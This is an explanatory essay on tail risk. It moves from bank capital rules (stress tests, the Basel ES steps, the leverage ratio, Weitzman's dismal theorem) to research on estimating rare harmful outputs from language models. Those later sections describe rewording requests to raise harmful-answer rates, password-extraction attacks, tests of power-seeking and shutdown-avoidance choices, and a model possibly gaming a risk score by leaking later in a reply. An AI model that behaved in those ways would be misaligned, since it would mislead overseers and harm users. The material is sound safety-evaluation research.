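Barr would rather stop using the test to set capital. Banks would instead face a higher fixed requirement, and the Fed could keep its models private, change them quickly and run many scenarios. This would remove most of the reward for gaming and most of the legal case for publishing the models, but Barr accepts that a fixed requirement would fit each bank's risks less closely. Much of the dispute comes from using one test for two purposes. A capital rule should be predictable and open to challenge, but a search for hidden weaknesses works better if banks cannot prepare for it.

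### Scenarios written by language models

Writing scenarios takes time, and people tend to repeat the crises they remember, so language models might seem well suited to the job. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, Soleimani (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Meta's much older Llama-3.1-8B to generate recession scenarios for the G7 economies. Each of the 30 prompts described a different kind of crisis and indicated how far growth should fall. The models returned figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, along with an explanation. Soleimani then used the figures to simulate three months of losses on a portfolio of 60% American shares, 30% government bonds and 10% gold.

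| | 95% VaR | 95% ES | ES divided by VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past market data | 4.9% | 9.1% | 1.86 |
| Average under GPT's scenarios | about 19% | about 22% | about 1.15 |

The scenarios moved the whole distribution towards larger losses without making its tail heavier, or as Soleimani puts it, the method "shifts the mean, not the tail". The simulation drew daily returns from a normal distribution, so any scenario would have given a thin tail, whether a language model or an expert wrote it. When the average loss is zero, a normal distribution's ES is only about 1.25 times its VaR at the 95% level, and shifting the average towards larger losses brings the ratio closer to 1.

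The prompts largely determined how severe the scenarios were. The average fall in growth in GPT's scenarios was close to the middle of the range the prompt suggested, and the ten most severe scenarios all came from one prompt about an emerging-market crisis. When Soleimani removed the suggested ranges, the average shortfall in growth shrank from 3.85 to 2.20 percentage points, so asking GPT for a severe recession without giving a range would have produced a fairly mild one.

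The explanations also did not reliably match the numbers. Among the more severe scenarios, those with worse-sounding explanations did not consistently have larger falls in growth, although the automatic classifier that rated the wording had not been checked against human judgement. The arithmetic was inconsistent in about 90% of Llama's scenarios and in none of GPT's.

Soleimani recommends that people set the severity and use language models to work out how a crisis might spread and which industries it would hit. This seems sensible for the two models in the study, but both are small, and GPT ran with its reasoning turned off. Stronger models may be better at judging how bad a recession could get. Their scenarios would still need a heavy-tailed loss simulation, because even a very good scenario cannot correct for simulating losses with a normal distribution.

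## Multipliers, floors and other margins for error

Even a severe scenario and a carefully chosen model can underestimate losses, so supervisors also build margins for error into the capital rules. The oldest is the multiplier of 3 in the 1996 Basle rules, which required a bank to hold capital of at least three times its ten-day 99% VaR. The committee cited fat tails, the possibility that the past is a poor guide to the future, and VaR's omission of intraday trading and exceptional market events, but none of these reasons explains why the multiplier should be 3 rather than some other number.

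### Where the 3 could come from

Gerhard Stahl, a German banking supervisor, supplied a mathematical justification afterwards in *Three Cheers* (1997). It starts from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation σ:

P(|L − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

If the distribution is symmetric, at most half of this probability belongs to losses, so the chance of a loss at least k standard deviations above the average is no more than 1/(2k²). Setting this bound equal to 1% gives k = √50, or about 7.07. A bank that assumes a normal distribution uses 2.33. The correct 99% VaR can therefore be up to about three times the bank's figure, provided that the average loss is zero and the bank has the right standard deviation.

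| Confidence level | Normal distribution | Most extreme symmetric distribution | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.64 | 3.16 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 7.07 | 3.0 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

At 99%, the full multiplier is needed only for an unusual distribution with a 98% chance of no change, a 1% chance of losing 7.07 standard deviations and a 1% chance of gaining as much. A Student-t distribution with a tail index of 3 needs a multiplier of only 1.13. If the standard deviation is right, a multiplier of 3 is larger than most portfolios need.

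However, the estimated standard deviation is often wrong. If a bank measures a standard deviation of 1% in a calm year and it then rises to 3%, the increase uses up the whole margin and leaves nothing for a heavy tail. The multiplier can also be too small when the distribution is not symmetric. The insurance seller's VaR under a normal distribution would be 21.5, and three times that is 64.5, well short of a claim of 100.

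The argument fails completely when the variance is infinite, as it is for a power law with a tail index of 2 or below. The 99% loss is still finite, but the standard deviation no longer limits how large it can be. A bank would not discover this by checking its records, because every sample automatically satisfies Chebyshev's inequality. Even when the VaR is correct, losses above a fixed multiple of it are more frequent if the tail is heavier. A loss above three times the 99% VaR occurs about once in 2,700 days with a tail index of 3, and about once in 520 days with an index of 1.5.

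### The Basel calculation, step by step

The trading rules the Basel Committee finalised in 2019 rely less on a single multiplier and more on separate corrections. Suppose a bank's only trading position is a portfolio of investment-grade corporate bonds, and the bank has hedged away the risk from general interest rates. The portfolio's ten-day 97.5% ES in recent markets is 10.

The bank first recalculates ES for a crisis, using the worst twelve months for its portfolio since 2007. Some of today's products had no prices then, so it may use a smaller set of prices and rates, as long as these account for at least 75% of its current ES. If ES in recent markets is 10 with the full set and 8 with the smaller set, and the smaller set gives 16 for the crisis year, the bank scales up the full figure to 10 × 16/8 = 20.

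Ten days may be too short to sell the bonds in a crisis. The rules assume ten days for shares in large companies, 40 for the credit risk of investment-grade companies, 60 for that of riskier companies, and up to 120 for some complex products. For a portfolio with several horizons, the formula is

ES = √[ Σ ES_j² × (h_j − h_{j−1}) / 10 ]

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the horizons in days, starting with 10, and h₀ is 0. ES_j is the ten-day ES from risks with a horizon of at least h_j. For the bond portfolio, the formula simplifies to multiplying the ten-day ES by √(40/10), or 2, which gives 40. The formula uses the same square-root shortcut as a ten-day VaR scaled up from one day, so its result can be too low if bad days come in runs.

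A bank with several kinds of risk also gets only half the usual credit for diversification. It averages the ES of the whole portfolio with the sum of the ES figures for each kind of risk. If shares have an ES of 30, currencies 40 and the two together 50, the bank uses the average of 50 and 70, which is 60. This gives some protection if correlations rise in a crisis.

To include a price or rate in its ES model, a bank needs at least 100 real observations of it in a year, or 24 with no fewer than four in any 90 days. For a price or rate that doesn't meet either test, the bank must add the loss from a stress scenario at least as severe as the crisis ES. Suppose this adds 8 for the bond portfolio.

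The multiplier of 1.5 applies to the modelled ES but not to this add-on. The bank uses a 60-day average with the multiplier, unless the latest figure without it is higher. Stahl's reasoning would justify a larger multiplier, because the highest possible 97.5% ES for a symmetric distribution is 4.47 standard deviations, about 1.9 times the normal distribution's 2.34. A lower multiplier is defensible because the crisis data already cover part of the error in the standard deviation.

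Finally, the bank adds a charge for potential losses from company defaults, based on a one-year 99.9% VaR. A floor also requires the bank's risk-weighted assets, across all its businesses, to be at least 72.5% of what the regulators' standard formulas would give.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ES in recent markets | | 10 |
| Crisis period | 10 × 2 | 20 |
| Forty-day horizon | 20 × 2 | 40 |
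| Multiplier | 40 × 1.5 | 60 |
| Risks with too little data | 60 + 8 | 68 |
| Defaults | 68 + 12 | 80 |
| Floor, if the standard formula gives 120 | 72.5% of 120 | 87 |

The requirement is almost nine times the ES the bank started with. Much of the increase comes from the crisis data and the longer horizon, which correct errors supervisors already knew about. The multiplier and the floor allow for errors nobody has identified.

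Supervisors had good reason to want a floor. In a 2013 exercise, the Basel Committee asked 15 large banks to calculate capital for the same hypothetical portfolio, and the answers ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. A floor limits how far an optimistic model can lower a bank's capital requirement, but it doesn't help if the standard formula also underestimates the risk.

### The leverage ratio

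The leverage ratio uses no risk model. It divides a bank's capital by its total exposure, which includes its assets and some off-balance-sheet commitments. The Basel minimum is 3%, whether the assets are government bonds or loans to struggling companies.

A trader cannot avoid this limit by finding positions with a low VaR. At 3%, UBS's $50 billion of super senior holdings would have required $1.5 billion of capital, even though its managers regarded them as "VaR neutral". That capital would have covered only 7% of the $21.7 billion UBS wrote down on such slices, but the requirement would have made the holdings much less attractive to buy, because their yield was very low.

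Some evidence suggests that such a crude measure works. In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England examined data on about 100 large banks from just before the financial crisis. The leverage ratio was better than the risk-weighted capital ratio at identifying the banks that later failed. This result may overstate how well the leverage ratio works, though, because many of those banks faced no leverage limit and so had little reason to manipulate the figure.

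Leverage limits and VaR limits can both force banks to sell in a falling market, but only VaR limits tighten when markets become turbulent.

The drawback is that a bank under a binding leverage limit needs the same capital for a safe asset as for a risky one. Suppose capital costs the bank six percentage points a year more than borrowing. Holding $100 of government bonds at a 5% requirement then costs an extra 30 cents a year. A dealer who earns 10 cents a year on those bonds will do less of that business or switch to riskier assets that pay more.

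American regulators gave this as a reason for easing the rule in November 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) describes the aim as reducing disincentives to lower-risk activities, such as trading in US Treasury markets. The largest banks had needed a buffer of 2% on top of the 3% minimum. The new buffer is half of a bank's surcharge for systemic importance, as calculated by one method, so a bank with a 2% surcharge needs 4% in total. According to the ABA Banking Journal, staff at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) estimated that this would lower requirements by $13 billion, or less than 2%, for the largest banking groups, and by $219 billion, or 28%, for their main bank subsidiaries. The groups can therefore move capital internally but can pay out little of it to shareholders.

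### Adoption in the United States and Europe

The United States has been slow to adopt the ES-based rules. Its regulators proposed a version in July 2023, which met what the law firm Debevoise (2026) calls "significant backlash". On 19 March 2026 they issued a new proposal that would replace VaR with a measure based on ES. The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposal by six votes to one, with Michael Barr dissenting (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Bank Regulatory Capital*, 2026).

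Michelle Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the board to approve final rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). The board is due to vote at an open meeting on 10 December, according to an investment newsletter that cites the official meeting notice (Gayed 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). Until then, the March proposal is the best guide to the rules, though the final version may differ.

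Under that proposal, banks could still use their own models for market risk, but not for credit or operational risk. Gayed notes that the threshold for the market-risk rules would rise from $1 billion to $5 billion of trading assets and liabilities, so the rules would apply to fewer banks.

Federal Reserve staff estimated how the proposal and related changes would affect the capital requirements of the largest, most internationally active banks (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*).

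| Change | Effect on required common equity |
|---|---|
| New Basel rules | +1.4% |
| Lower surcharge for systemically important banks | −3.8% |
| Stress test: smaller trading and operational losses | −4.3% |
| Stress test: other changes | +1.9% |
| Total | −4.8% |

The switch to ES thus comes with a cut in overall capital. Higher requirements for trading account for the increase in the first row, and lower requirements for ordinary lending offset most of it. Aiken and colleagues expect total capital for trading and operational risk to stay about the same, because the stress test would project smaller losses from both.

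The European Commission has twice postponed the EU's version of the trading rules, and in June 2025 moved the start to 1 January 2027. The Bank of England chose the same date for its standard formula, but delayed the rules on banks' own models until 1 January 2028. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* explains that the EU and Britain apply the 72.5% floor to market risk, while the American proposal does not. According to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, other countries may respond by relaxing their own rules. A bank in a country without the floor would then depend more on its own model being right.

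### What the margins cost

The banks' main complaint is that the margins add up to more than the risks justify. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which represents derivatives dealers and their customers, collected estimates from the eight American banks that regulators class as globally systemically important. ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) estimates that market-risk capital would rise by about 89% if every desk used the standard formula, and by about 30% with the models regulators have currently approved. These figures are compatible with the Federal Reserve's 1.4%, which covers all of a bank's capital and includes the lower requirements for lending. But ISDA's figures leave out the offsetting change to the stress test, so they overstate the increase that trading desks would notice.

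Some objections concern double counting. Under the proposal, certain risks with too little data would enter both the ES calculation and the add-on. ISDA would count them once and compensate elsewhere, for instance by raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.57. It estimates that this would still reduce risk-weighted assets by $6 billion. It also wants more credit for hedges in the default charge, which accounts for about half of market-risk capital under the new rules.

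A bank can lend the money its shareholders provide, so a higher capital requirement doesn't directly remove funds from the economy. It can still reduce lending, because shareholders usually expect a higher return than depositors and because a bank can meet a higher ratio by shrinking. Reint Gropp and colleagues found in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (2019) that European banks largely shrank to meet the higher requirements regulators set in 2011. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argue in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013) that the long-run cost of higher requirements is much smaller than banks suggest, because more capital makes a bank safer and its investors should therefore accept a lower return.

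Activity can also move to lenders outside the banking rules. Aiken and colleagues think excessive requirements for mortgages and other traditional business "may have accelerated" this shift. If the new lenders have less capital than the banks did, a rule that makes banks safer could leave the financial system no safer.

The Basel Committee tried to weigh the costs of extra capital against its benefits in *An Assessment of the Long-Term Economic Impact of Stronger Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (2010). It estimated that each percentage point of extra capital raises the interest rate on loans by 0.13 points and lowers annual output by 0.09%. In the median estimate, a banking crisis costs 63% of a year's output, spread over many years. Multiplying that loss by the committee's estimates of how much extra capital reduces the chance of a crisis gives the following benefits.

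| Capital ratio | Annual chance of a crisis | Benefit (share of annual output) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% to 8% | 4.6% to 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| 10% to 11% | 1.4% to 1.0% | 0.25% | 0.09% |
| 14% to 15% | 0.4% to 0.3% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

The first increases are easily worth their cost, but the last is not. These ratios use older definitions, so they do not show whether today's requirements are too high. The result also depends on how bad a crisis is. The committee's estimates of the loss ranged from 19% of a year's output, if the economy recovers fully, to 158%, if the damage is large and permanent. With a loss of 158%, even the step from 14% to 15% is worth its cost.

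According to Aiken and colleagues, large American banks have added more than $1 trillion in capital since the 2008 crisis. This supports the view that further increases would bring smaller benefits, but it isn't evidence that a cut would be harmless.

### How much caution a heavy tail justifies

The Basel Committee could do this calculation because it assumed that a crisis has a finite cost. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman examined what happens when the cost has no limit.

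Weitzman's argument begins with the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people who consume less. In a common formula, its value is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone left with 1% of it.

Even if the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, nobody knows its standard deviation. Someone who estimates it from limited data should allow for error by using a Student-t distribution, which has power-law tails. The probability that consumption falls by a factor of at least e^x then declines only as a power of x, while the value of a dollar after a fall by a factor of e^x is e^(2x). With a tail index of 3, raising x from 1 to 10 makes the fall 1,000 times less likely but the dollar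 about 66 million times more valuable.

Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power law, so the expected value of a dollar saved for the future is infinite whatever the tail index. Expected Shortfall becomes infinite only when the index is 1 or below. Weitzman called his result the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it means that society should give up almost everything today to make the future slightly safer.

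Weitzman did not recommend doing so. A limit on how bad things can get makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on that limit. Suppose η is 2 and the worst case has a one in a million chance of happening. If consumption can fall only to 1% of today's level, the worst case adds 0.01 to the expected value of a future dollar. If it can fall to 0.01%, the worst case adds 100. Data on ordinary conditions provide almost no evidence about which limit is right.

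William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The value of a dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, which implies that people would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of extinction. They do not behave that way towards asteroids, for instance. Nordhaus also pointed out that governments can learn and change course before the worst happens, though this is a weaker argument for a disaster that arrives suddenly or is irreversible by the time anyone recognises it.

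Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, agreed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that the value of a dollar must have an upper limit. With such a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending on precaution than a heavy-tailed one if the thin-tailed distribution gives moderately bad outcomes a higher probability. Pindyck thought that a large enough chance of a very bad outcome could still justify strict policies, whatever the shape of the tail.

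These replies remove the infinity, but Weitzman's practical difficulty remains because someone still has to choose the limit. The choice is easy for the insurance seller, because a claim can never exceed 100 and capital beyond that adds no protection. A banking supervisor can work from past crises, but estimates of their cost differ by a factor of about eight. The range could be far wider for a catastrophe with no precedent.

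Society also faces several possible catastrophes, and it cannot spend most of its income on each. Ian Martin and Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that judging them one at a time can therefore give the wrong answer. Even if preventing each disaster would be worth the cost on its own, the best plan may be to prevent only some of them.

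## Estimating how often an AI model fails badly

An AI developer can test a model on many more queries than a bank has trading days to observe, but users will run the model far more often than the developer did. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to one query in a million. A test of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while ten million queries from users would produce ten dangerous replies on average. If the model passes all 10,000 test queries, we can conclude from the rule of three only that its failure rate is probably below 0.03%, which could still mean 3,000 failures in ten million queries.

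Such a failure is hard to see in an average score, even when the tests happen to include it. If a dangerous reply scores 1 and a harmless one 0, a one-in-a-million failure raises the true average by 0.000001. A rude tone in 1% of replies, scored 0.1 each, would raise it by 0.001, a thousand times as much.

Safety training can make bad failures harder to detect. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs, and that later training only makes those outputs improbable. The failures are then in the tail of the distribution, where a test of ordinary size is unlikely to find them.

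Whether a model fails depends on which query it receives and which answer it happens to give, since it can answer the same query differently each time. The elicitation probability is the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour, and the overall failure rate is its average across all queries. A model that always fails on one query in a million has the same overall failure rate as a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any query. But anyone who finds one of those queries can make the first model fail at will.

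### Reporting the worst test scores

The simplest improvement on an average is to report a tail statistic as well. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, put 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven language models, which newer ones have since replaced. Three language models acted as judges and rated each reply from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. The four ratings, h₁ to h₄, then gave a single harm score:

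L = −[ ln(1 − h₁) + ln(1 − h₂) + ln(1 − h₃) + ln(1 − h₄) ]

A reply rated 0.5 on all four counts scores 2.8, and one rated 0.99 on a single count and 0 on the rest scores 4.6. Abhishek and colleagues used the 95% ES of these scores, the average over the worst 45 or so prompts, as their main measure. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Average score | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|
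| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

The results of Abhishek and colleagues only weakly support their claim that averages hide large differences in the tail. The average and the ES rank all eleven models in the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. Even that swap could be chance, since about a fifth of the pairs, mostly models with similar scores, were too close to separate statistically. The highest average is 14 times the lowest, while the highest ES is only 5 times the lowest. The ES is more useful for setting a limit. For instance, a buyer who would accept an ES of at most 4 could choose among five of the eleven models.

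The scores do not estimate real-world harm. A model can score well by refusing to answer. Two of the three judges were also among the models they rated, and one of those two got the best score.

More importantly, ES still reflects only the prompts in the test. If a dangerous kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000 real queries, a random sample of 901 would have a 91% chance of containing none. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so a prompt with a 1% elicitation probability would usually have looked safe. Even with perfect data, the 95% ES would barely change in response to very rare failures. It can give a failure at most 20 times its weight in the average, so a one-in-a-million failure with a loss of 1 would raise it by only 0.00002.

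### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss if it collects only one answer per request. They tested five fairly small models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests, using 313 such requests with no tricks to get around that training. Each model answered every request once, always choosing the most likely next word, and then gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request.

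| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, asked once | Requests with at least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Most of these requests would look safe in an ordinary test. But generating and judging more than three million answers per model is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful ones more often, and then corrected for the alteration:

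estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of that answer is p(xᵢ) under the original model and q(xᵢ) under the altered one.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time, with each harmful answer 5,000 times as likely as before. About 250 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful. Each counts for 1/5,000, so they add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability of one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer and estimating zero. Seeing even one would make the estimate at least 20 times too high.

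The formula gives the right probability on average, as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But if the altered model produces some of those answers very rarely, most samples will miss them and the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues therefore kept the altered model close to the original and used a tenth of the requests to choose the version whose estimates varied least.

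Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers, though they used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made things up in response to leading questions. The method helped more when the behaviour was rarer.

The comparison does not cover the rarest failures, because Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary samples. A request with a true one-in-10,000 probability of a harmful answer has a 37% chance of being left out. For one request, the method estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible number of ordinary samples.

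Small changes in wording can also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. This was the highest of 25 estimates, so luck may have inflated it, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

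The method needs a judge that recognises harmful answers and access to the model's internal weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions and on models that do not reason at length before answering.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare probabilities without access to a model's weights. Its method searches in stages for prompts that produce increasingly severe behaviour. If one prompt in ten reaches some level of severity and one in ten of those reaches the next, six such stages give a probability of one in a million, and each stage needs only a modest number of tests. The paper applies the method to replies that consume extreme amounts of computing resources. It worked on ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200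 evaluations. However, the probabilities are for prompts from the method's own generator, so they may differ greatly from the rates real users would experience.

### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the other source of chance, the input. They asked how often random text would make very small language models choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). Each model always picked its most likely token, so all the randomness came from the text. They ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

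Two of the methods used importance sampling, concentrating on inputs that made the token more likely. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activity on random inputs. The better of those two split the activity into two uncorrelated parts, treated them as independent, and paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 real observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

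Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q against the true probability p with the penalty

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 0 for a correct estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low, so it is larger for estimates that are falsely reassuring. Importance sampling did best, followed by the method that recombined the two parts. The simplest extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve, hardly improved on a constant guess.

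Importance sampling requires finding at least some inputs that cause the failure, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A model that misbehaves only on a secret signal could pose a similar difficulty, which is one reason Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation.

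A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), examines the assumption that the parts used to build the artificial observations are independent. Two quantities can be uncorrelated without being independent, and the internal activity of language models has heavy tails. Assuming independence mainly led to overestimates of how often rare events occur. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it could still lead a developer to work on the wrong failures.

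### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used information that an ordinary test throws away. Two queries may both produce a safe reply even though one had a one in a billion chance of going wrong and the other a one in a hundred chance. Jones and colleagues measured the elicitation probability p of every test query and converted it to a score:

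ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect the highest scores to follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

for high enough scores. A tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores and extends the line. With 1,000 test queries, those ten scores run from roughly the one-in-100 query to the one-in-1,000 query. In the example below, the line happens to be such that −ln p halves with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

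| Riskiest query in | Elicitation probability | Score ψ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 | −0.14 | forecast |

A test with one reply per query would almost certainly find no failures here, but the extrapolation predicts that a million uses will include a query that fails about a third of the time.

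The tester needs a way to measure tiny elicitation probabilities with little computation. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. This takes a single run of the model, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The calculation leaves out all the other ways of conveying the same information, so it can understate the danger.

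Their main experiment covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four models made by the AI company Anthropic. They compared the straight line with a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than just the highest ten. The table also includes their forecasts of how often queries would exceed a set risk level and of the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one reply.

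| | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error for the riskiest query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Forecasts for the riskiest query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Typical error for how often queries exceed a set risk level (1,000 tests) | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| Typical error for the chance of at least one failure (1,000 tests) | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

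The log-normal model's typical error for the second kind of forecast rose from a factor of about 2,000 with 100 tests to about 11,000 with 1,000, probably because the additional tests mostly improved its fit to ordinary scores. A bank that fits a normal distribution to its daily returns has the same problem.

The straight line is clearly better, but its typical error, a factor of 50, is still large. Jones and colleagues also found that 72% of its forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. For both figures to be true, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

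The forecasts did better on less extreme probabilities. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself, under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. The typical error in forecasting the highest probability of a bad choice was about 15%, compared with about 30% for the log-normal model. In a smaller experiment that counted any harmful answer, not just one fixed sentence, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

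A model can be dangerous even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Someone who keeps asking may therefore get a harmful answer without finding an especially effective question.

Jones and colleagues forecast failures for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source.

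### Why the line can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors come from. For the highest score in a large deployment, they proved that the forecast minus the actual score is approximately

rank noise + curvature − missing inputs

Rank noise arises because the tester doesn't know how rare the highest test score is. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as roughly a one-in-1,000 event, but there is a 10% chance that it is rarer than one in 10,000. When the line is fitted to ten scores, this noise on average makes it rise too fast and the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

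If the tail curves, the forecast is too low when scores rise faster than the line at higher ranks and too high when they level off. Unlike rank noise, curvature depends on the model, so experience with one model may not transfer to another.

Inputs missing from the test can only make the forecast too low. If a dangerous kind of prompt makes up one in a hundred million prompts, a test of a million will probably not include it, but ten billion uses will include about a hundred. If the test misses it, the scores describe only the tail of the other prompts, even if the line fits those scores well.

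Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic messages from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For one set of messages, chosen to illustrate a large error, with 250 in the test and 2,050 held back, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

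These results probably differ from Jones and colleagues' because the queries differ. Jones and colleagues generated theirs from the same instructions, whereas real users send many kinds of message, so a small sample of their messages is more likely to miss a dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that even two sources of queries that are almost identical by standard statistical measures can have very different worst cases at a large enough scale.

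### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried changing the model so that the straight line would fit it better. At each training step, they split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large set representing later use. They used the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large one, then adjusted the model to reduce the error.

A model could become more predictable by becoming more likely to fail. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore excludes any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score.

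They tested it on a game in which a small language model has to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none. Training with the new method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 for passwords the model had not seen before. Training the model directly to keep the secret, correcting the forecast afterwards, or doing both cut it by a factor of less than 6. The direct training and the new method reduced the highest probability of a leak by about the same amount.

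In a second test, a program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, which were common in only about 0.15% of layouts. The new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but training the program to perform better cut it by a factor of 15. The new method had an advantage only after a further correction to the forecasts, which raised its factor to 52 and the other to 26. All these factors are for squared error, so a factor of 60 means the error itself fell by a factor of about 8, and a factor of 14 means it fell by a factor of nearly 4.

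On the real toxic messages, Schwarzer and Niekum used a version of the main method that changes the model as little as possible, after earlier attempts with the main method had ruined the model's replies. This version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of messages.

Training on a risk score can also teach a model to do well on the score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none after.

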